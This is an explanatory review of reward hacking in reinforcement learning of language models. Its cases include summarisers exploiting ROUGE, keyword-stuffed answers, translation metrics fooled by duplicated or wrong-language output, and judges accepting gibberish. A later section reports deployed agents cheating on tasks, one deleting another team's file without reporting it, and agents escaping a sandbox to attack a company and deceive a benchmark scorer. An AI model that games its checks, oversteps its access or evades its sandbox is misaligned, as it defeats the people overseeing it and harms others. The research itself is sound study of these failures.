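In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a small recurrent network to summarise news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained it on reference summaries, then continued training it in two ways, on ROUGE-L alone and on a mixture of ROUGE-L and the supervised loss.

The reinforcement step samples one summary and compares its ROUGE-L score with that of the summary the network writes when it always picks the most probable word. If the sample scores higher, its probability goes up, and if it scores lower, its probability goes down. The mixed objective is

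$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

The weight compensates for the different magnitudes of the two losses, so 0.9984 does not mean that the supervised part hardly matters.

For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
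|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. The paper's abstract obscures this by reporting that model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then saying that human evaluation favoured "our model". The good ratings were for a different model, the one trained on the mixed objective.

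A summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button shows what the raters disliked. It opens with two sentences taken almost unchanged from the article and ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's summary scored 44 and the supervised model's scored 42. Paulus and colleagues found that short, cut-off sentences near the end were the most common fault.

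The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why such fragments pay. With a reference of $m$ words and a summary of $n$ words, $F_1$ simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

Adding a word to the summary adds 1 to the denominator of $F_1$ and, if the word extends the match, 2 to the numerator. The expected score therefore rises whenever the word's chance of extending the match is greater than $F_1/2$. At this model's average $F_1$ of 0.39, that threshold is about one in five. "In" and "and" plausibly exceed it, and both occur in the reference summary of the Button story. Stray full stops probably don't lower the score, since ROUGE software usually ignores punctuation.

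ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. Training on it produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. ROUGE training may also have encouraged repetition, but the ratings could hardly have reflected this, because the software prevented any three-word sequence from appearing twice in a summary.

Mixing in the supervised loss restored readability while keeping about half of the gain in ROUGE-1. Reference summaries don't end in "In. And.", so the supervised loss keeps making such endings less probable. Google's translation team had used a similar mixture in 2016, which may be why its raters saw no drop in quality. The mixture did not make the summaries accurate. In the mixed model's summary, Button is someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", and in the supervised model's, he goes to Azerbaijan. The raters scored readability and relevance, but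 not accuracy.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a summarisation model with a reward learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. People rated its summaries above those from models trained on ROUGE. OpenAI's experiments on summarising Reddit posts followed a year later.

### Why newer models seem to do better

Overlap rewards have worked better with large pre-trained models, as in the BLEUBERI experiments. No experiment isolates the reason, but the most likely one is the starting model. The 2017 network already wrote fragments before it was trained on ROUGE. Its supervised summary of the Button story contains the two-word sentence "The Briton." A modern language model very rarely ends a summary with a string of loose prepositions, so the reward has little of this behaviour to reinforce.

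The newer runs may also have stopped sooner. The main BLEU experiment ran for 1,250 updates, while one pass over the 287,113 training articles used in 2017 takes about 5,700 updates.

Part of the improvement comes from which models researchers compare, since BLEU's good results came from models with little instruction tuning. Using ROUGE-L as the reward lowered GPT-4's rating of Li and colleagues' tuned 3-billion-parameter model, but far less than it had lowered readability in 2017, and the answers were presumably still in whole sentences. An overlap reward seems to do less damage to stronger models, and the damage seems harder to detect.

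### An answer made only of keywords

Pre-training does not always prevent a model from writing nonsense. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used a method they called IF-RLVR (IF stands for instruction following) to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to obey constraints that a program can check. The model had already been trained on example answers and preference comparisons.

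The training constraints came from two sets. IFEval, the standard benchmark for this skill, has 25 templates, such as a minimum number of words or a list of required keywords, each with a short Python function that checks it. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 templates, many of them for skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying from the prompt. To build a training prompt, they took an instruction from the Tulu 3 data and appended between one and five or six constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other. The reward for an answer is

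$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the check for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight set by the trainer. An answer earns credit for each constraint it meets and none for doing what the instruction asks.

They ran GRPO for about 2,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. They tested the model on IFEval and IFBench, their new benchmark of 58 constraints that do not occur in training, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They also ran general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's answers.

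| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Constraint reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the second IFBench score, but elsewhere that figure belongs to a model trained from Qwen2.5.)

Training with the constraint reward improved the model's score by 11 points on familiar constraints and 19 on new ones, so it had learned more than the 54 templates it trained on. But it became worse at answering ordinary requests, losing over a third of its AlpacaEval 2 score, a drop the paper describes as slight. Its score on school mathematics hardly changed, which suggests that it had not lost its abilities in general.

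In a second test, GPT-4.1 graded how well the model's answers to the benchmark prompts did the task, using copies of the prompts with the constraints removed. The model also scored lower on this test after training than before. The test is a little unfair to the trained model, because obeying an awkward constraint can make even the best possible answer worse, and GPT-4.1 was not given the constraints. The AlpacaEval 2 result is cleaner evidence, since its prompts are ordinary requests without such added constraints.

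The paper includes one of the worst outputs. The task in the prompt is to find the price cut that maximises daily profit for a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off the price. The response must also contain at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted passages. The right answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, which gives a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model repeated the five required words in bold and included no mathematics.

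The checks were all correct, since the keywords were present and highlighted and "interview" occurred often enough. But the program didn't test whether the response answered the shop's question. The training prompts probably made matters worse. The researchers filtered out constraints that conflict with each other, but they don't describe a similar filter for constraints that don't suit the task. Requiring 972 words and a mention of shoulders, for example, would rule out most good solutions to a short algebra problem.

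GRPO turns this gap into a strong signal. Suppose that each of the four constraints is worth 1, and that three of four rollouts solve the problem but fall short of 972 words, while the fourth is a long list of keywords. Each correct solution gets a reward of 3 and an advantage of −0.58, while the keyword list gets a reward of 4 and an advantage of +1.73. Training would then make the three correct solutions less likely.

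### Adding a reward model

To repair the reward, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's opinion of the whole answer. With $S$ as the reward model's score and $V$ as the constraint reward, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it is about the reward model's average score. In the flower-shop example, if the three real solutions score above 7 and the keyword list below it, the rewards become 4, 4, 4 and 3.5. The advantages are then +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, the exact reverse of before. A good answer gains 1.5 points over a bad one, so it still earns more if it meets one fewer constraint, but not if it meets two fewer. The step at 7 also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model, since a score of 12 earns no more than a score of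 8.

The repair recovered most of the policy's loss on AlpacaEval 2, raising the score from 21.3 to 31.6. The policy kept 5 of the 11 points it had gained on IFEval, but only 4.5 of the 19 it had gained on IFBench. The paper describes the loss in instruction following as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of nearly 15 points on IFBench's unseen constraints.

The reward model may not have caused all of that drop. The repaired run used 1,100 steps and 8 rollouts per prompt, each about half the number in the original run. In another experiment, the same starting model, trained on a smaller set of prompts with only the constraint reward, scored 89.65 on IFEval but 30.6 on IFBench. A policy can therefore score near 30 on new constraints even without a reward model. Measuring how much the repair lowered the score would require a run that matched the original in data, steps and rollouts.

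The other experiments test how well constraint-following transfers, and they suggest that variety in the training data matters. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone. Starting from an untuned Llama model that reasons before it answers gave a score of 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the tuned Tulu model.

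More varied constraints would not have prevented the keyword answer, however, because the task itself would still have been unscored. The gate in MT-R1-Zero had a similar gap, which let some models fill the required reasoning section with placeholder text.

### Translations into the wrong language

Learned translation metrics such as COMETKiwi judge the whole answer, but their errors are harder to predict than those of a keyword counter. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found several such errors while trying to improve translation for languages with few reference translations. Their reward was MetricX, which can score a translation using only the source sentence, from −25 to 0 (best). They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, using GRPO with a KL weight of 0.01.

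After training on MetricX alone, the model wrote 92.43% of its translations in the wrong language, up from 7.67% before. The researchers measured this with a language-identification program, because MetricX cannot tell which language the prompt asked for. They give four faulty outputs for an English sentence about USA Gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese:

| Output | MetricX |
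|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented ending | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |

All four are within about 3 points of a perfect score on a 25-point scale, and the one with the invented ending scores best. The Korean text also scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET, another learned metric, so checking with a second metric of the same type would not have revealed the problem.

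Writing the output twice exploits how these networks learned to score. MetricX and xCOMET can work with or without a reference translation, and either way they receive a single string of text. If the policy writes its translation, then a heading, then the same translation again, the network can treat the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model did this in all of its outputs in an early run, but the two 8-billion-parameter models never did. Small models are more prone to repeating themselves, which may be how the duplication first appeared in the rollouts, but the paper does not test this.

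The repaired reward, named WALAR, adds two checks:

$$r=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ \text{MetricX}+20\,F_{\text{align}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F_{\text{align}}$ compares the source and the translation word by word, using embeddings to decide which words correspond. It is an $F_1$ score, so invented words lower its precision and omitted ones lower its recall. A model can exploit this check by copying words from the source, because a copied word corresponds perfectly to itself. The researchers therefore use a program to find passages in another language and mask them before scoring.

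The table shows how each part affects translations from seven major test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for multilingual text, and the xCOMET score is set to zero for every translation in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
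| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The first two columns of figures may cover a different set of translations from the last two. The reference translations average 62 tokens. Outputs of 40 tokens may leave out content, or they may be in a language that needs fewer tokens, such as English.

With only the language check, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by three. BLEU had fallen similarly in MT-R1-Zero when COMETKiwi was the only quality score. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the lower spBLEU to padded translations. Adding word alignment brought the translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU above its starting point, but lowered xCOMET by half a point. The researchers used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 because training directly on one learned metric can inflate the scores of another.

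With the repair, training also improved translations on measures that were not part of the reward. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the reference translations, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Human annotators compared translations from the trained and original models in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

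### Repetition late in training

The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter translation model for 33 languages that was also trained with GRPO. Its reward combined xCOMET, ratings by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a score for how many key terms the translation shared with the reference. Late in training, models tended to repeat themselves so much that the team thought training could collapse. The team added a program that detects repeated patterns and subtracts a penalty from the reward.

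This case is weaker evidence of gaming than the others. The description of the reward omits how often the repetition occurred and whether repetitive translations scored higher. If they did, the policy was exploiting one of the three scores, perhaps as the small Qwen model exploited MetricX. Otherwise, the repetition was a sign of unstable training, like the random digits in the 20-character summaries. A penalty would discourage repetition in both cases, so the team's use of one doesn't show which explanation is correct. The timing suggests that the repetition worsened with more training, so a short trial run could have missed it.

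### Cheating by deployed models

In all these cases the researchers knew the reward, so they could trace the fault to it. That is much harder with commercial models, because their developers rarely publish their rewards in full. The best public comparison of how often such models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. In its reward-hacking benchmark, 20 models carry out ordinary tasks as agents, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

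Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes scenarios covering 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

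| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. If each model had 125 runs, a single run accounts for 0.8%, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

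The tracker does not show whether training rewards caused the cheating or, if they did, which ones. It covers finished models, and two models can differ in size, data, safety training and rewards at once. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from Google, differ by 55 points, but the results do not show which change in training caused the gap. "Reward hacking" also has a broader meaning in the benchmark than in research on training. The agent that deleted the file crossed a boundary, but it may never have been rewarded for anything similar.

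In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The agents were clearly pursuing a score, but it is again unclear which rewards, if any, had taught them to pursue scores in this way. Finding out requires experiments in which the researchers control the reward and know where its errors are.

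## Which checker errors a policy learns to exploit

The harm a checker's errors do in training depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger them than on how often they occur. A checker that errs at random on one answer in five may do little damage, but one that accepts any answer containing a certain word can ruin the policy, even if it rarely errs at the start. The best evidence comes from experiments that plant known errors in a checker or score every answer with a second, better checker during training.

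### Random errors

Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about it. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The difference is

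$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$, and a coin flip has $J=0$. If the policy answers correctly with probability $c$, the average reward is $\rho_+ + Jc$. GRPO subtracts this average, which on average leaves $J(1-c)$ for a correct answer and $-Jc$ for a wrong one. With a perfect checker, these values would be $1-c$ and $-c$, so random errors multiply the training signal by $J$.

Suppose the checker rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so $J = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and the policy is right a quarter of the time. The average reward is 0.375. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average, which is 0.525 above that, compared with 0.75 above the average under a perfect checker. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$, doesn't make up for this reduction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of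 correct and wrong answers is then $J/\sigma$, which is 1.45 in this example and 2.31 with a perfect checker.

Their model of GRPO predicts that the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is positive, the policy eventually becomes fully accurate and noise affects only the speed. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it unlearns what it knew. When they flipped rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$. But if training has a fixed length, slower learning also means lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that the clean run reached 20.8, while the runs with $J=0.3$ reached only about 15 or 16.

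Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance of noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. For each group of rollouts, they inverted all the test results together with probability $p$. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average update is $1-2p$ times the clean one. The clean runs scored 0.890 late in training. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, though at 20% the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Noise of 30% lowered the score by two points, and 40% lowered it substantially.

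Noise lowered scores more when it was applied to rollouts or tests individually. At a rate of 10%, the best scores were 0.864 with noise on individual rollouts and 0.854 with noise on individual tests, compared with about 0.89 for noise shared by the whole group and 0.900 without noise. $J$ is 0.8 in all these cases. Shared noise either preserves or reverses the ranking of a group's rollouts, while separate flips scramble it, and the division by the standard deviation then acts on the scrambled scores. These comparisons rest on two runs per setting for the separate flips.

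Gupta and Joshi list further exceptions. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where $J=0.4$ and learning should only have slowed. In another study, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the starting model.

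### Errors planted in an arithmetic task

A policy can't learn to exploit random flips in a checker's verdicts, because no feature of an answer predicts them. But real checkers usually make the same mistake whenever they are given the same kind of answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO and four rollouts per problem. In each run, they added one kind of error to an otherwise perfect checker.

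True accuracy followed one of three courses. In a delay, it rose more slowly than in clean training but reached nearly the same level. In a plateau, it rose and then stalled well below that level, and in a collapse it fell. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.6 | 16.2 | – |
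| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

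"Delay" understates the effect on OLMo, whose score of 80.0 is 13.5 points below the clean run. The plateaus also reflect less learning than their scores suggest, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3 with less random sampling. A policy that stalls at 64 has therefore learned little beyond favouring its more probable answers.

Systematic false negatives about format did hardly any lasting harm, because the policy could stop using formats the checker rejected. With the 10% tolerance, the policy soon learned to get close enough to the right answer that almost every rollout earned the reward by about step 50. Rewards within each group then no longer differed, so learning stopped.

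The two trigger words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, which it could not run, and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

These patterns held across three random seeds, under two other versions of GRPO, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

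### Conditional advantage

To measure whether a trigger tends to accompany good answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

$$C_t=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i\text{ contains }t}A^*_i$$

The sum runs over the $n_t$ sampled answers that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would have under a perfect checker. Suppose two of four sampled answers are correct, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A word that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.33, while a word that appears only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −1.

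They then used three-word phrases as triggers and trained OLMo about 60 times, once for each phrase. All the phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
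| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The policy learned to use them while solving the problem, and once they appeared in all the responses, the reward no longer depended on the answer. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared and did no harm.

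The rare trigger phrases died out even though an answer containing one always earned full reward. Correct answers also earned full reward, and early in training they outnumbered the answers that contained a rare phrase. Presumably training reinforced the patterns in correct answers first, and these seldom included the phrase.

A trigger that the policy never produces can't harm it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve looked like that of the clean run. False positives for answers of a certain length were also hard to exploit, unless that length was close to the one the policy would have settled on anyway.

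Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger. A policy that can do the sums earns the reward every time, so an unreliable trigger increases reward only while the policy is still bad at the task.

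### When the initial error rate misleads

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. With a 10% tolerance and a right answer of 79.637, the full range runs from about 71.7 to 87.6. Halving it meant the checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, and could collapse where the full range had caused only a plateau.

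The one-sided region pushes the policy towards overestimating or underestimating, because the right answer lies at the region's edge. A policy that can only estimate the sum does best by aiming inside the region, to one side of the right answer. In the full region the right answer lies in the middle, so the policy does best by aiming at it.

A very high error rate can also be misleading, because a policy may find a way around the errors. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At the start it rejected nearly all correct answers, so $J$ was close to zero, and the theory of random errors predicts almost no learning. But Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to add. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify them. The errors delayed learning in both runs but did not prevent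 it.

When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker.

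### Lists of labels in place of rules

Checkers in ordinary use also have gaps that nobody planted. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that makes some of them go east. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the answer to the given trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. It therefore also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which lists the directions without giving a rule.

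Their stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it applies the answer. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails the strict one counts as a shortcut.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times and GPT-5 nano took it 368 times, including on 74% of the hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini took it 83 times at its highest reasoning effort and never at low effort. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by naming every individual car. Eight models that, as far as is known, were not trained with RLVR never took the shortcut.

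Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take the shortcut. The comparison supports this only loosely, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR never took the shortcut either. A later OLMo version with more RLVR training took it 13 times.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained twice for about 500 steps, with only the checker changed. With the ordinary checker as the reward, the training reward and the strict checker's score rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict checker as the reward, no gap appeared.

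A list of labels is never a correct rule, so by Egashira and colleagues' account, lists should either disappear or make the true score collapse. Instead, the true score only stalled, perhaps because puzzles differ in difficulty. If every rollout for a hard puzzle fails, all their true advantages are zero, so using a list there doesn't lower the true score. The policy can keep using real rules where it can find them and use lists for the rest.

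### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests can also accept wrong programs consistently, but in one experiment the policy did not learn to exploit this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 Python problems. Five runs used the problems' original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and five used roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps.

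The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the policies trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower than those trained on the generated tests (90% confidence interval from 0.4 higher to 0.7 lower). The new problems were scored with the generated tests, which should have favoured the policies trained on such tests and widened the gap.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the generated ones. About 48% contained real bugs. Many of the other disagreements came from the test suites, so counting every disagreement as a false positive would roughly double the false-positive count. In two other model families, 45% and 63% of such programs contained real bugs.

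The share of falsely rewarded programs was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest group of bugs, all 55 programs were different. This may explain why the false rewards did no harm. A bug that passes three tests on one problem is usually no use on the next, so the policy had no general strategy to learn. The result comes from small models and short runs, and a stronger policy might find a trick that works across problems, such as recognising the tests.

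### Rules and models as checkers

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and a policy can't exploit these errors. A language model can recognise more of those answers, but it also makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. Huang and colleagues combined the two by having a small model recheck any answer the rules rejected. The recheck can only add acceptances, so any new mistakes are false positives.

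In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. It reached 55.0 when rules alone checked its answers during training, and 57.3 when an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model checked them as well. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. But with the fine-tuned checker in the reward, the policy's best score was only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

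The ordinary model had the same weakness. Meaningless symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time in a separate test, yet no policy exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the trick, so the model's good result in training doesn't mean that it is safe. The most robust checker was a 3-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Trick answers of the main types fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and during training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

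*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a general-purpose model worked better as a training checker than models fine-tuned for checking, and that a strong model matters most when answers are hard to verify. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model, close to the clean score of 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the checker's reward rose. Both checkers recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one accepted more failing ones.

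### Seven faulty checkers for explanations

Most of these experiments score only whether the answer is right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also score the reasons exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the policy has to explain the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can work out which features determined each decision. The true reward is an $F_1$ score that compares those features with the ones the explanation cites.

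They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this reward and seven faulty versions of it. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, or how often it gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two results, each comes from a separate run.

| Reward | Selection error | True reward after training |
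|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Only the decision has to be right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
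| A language model reads the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the two rewards that had no penalty for citing too many features. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. If those eight include the three, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55 while the faulty reward is at its maximum. The reward that checked only whether the decision was right failed differently, because nearly every rollout earned it from the start, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no training signal.

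The last three rewards in the table did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO learns from the ranking within a group.

Random misreading did almost as much damage as the exploitable rewards. It left the policy worse than before training, which slower learning can't explain. One reason may be that a 15% error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of the scores. Another may be that random errors inside an $F_1$ score, unlike those in a right-or-wrong reward, don't average out to a scaled-down version of the true score. The derivation of $J$ therefore doesn't carry over to graded metrics.

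Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula in which the damage grows with selection error and with the share of steps that have a training signal. With both held equal, an optimistic checker, which scores explanations too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one. Ten further runs tested the "enough to fix the decision" reward with other software and, in some runs, another model. The reward did damage in all ten, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. None of the possible causes the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

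### What decides the outcome

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for when exploitation grows. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which changing the weights makes that kind of answer more probable. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, and training follows the exact gradient, then $q$ rises when

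$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The left-hand term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours the accepted errors over the correct answers. The other term is never negative, and it grows with $q$. While accepted errors are rare, whether they become more common therefore depends on how they relate to correct answers, which fits the results for rare trigger phrases. Once they are common, rewarding them makes them more common still.

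Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent conflict between "an imperfect checker is good enough" and "checker errors cause collapse" comes from differences in the type of error. The results showing that training tolerates errors come mainly from random flips, while the collapses come mainly from false positives that the policy could learn to trigger. Errors that a policy can't exploit can still reduce its accuracy. In one study they describe, the answer keys contained a model's own typical mistakes, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

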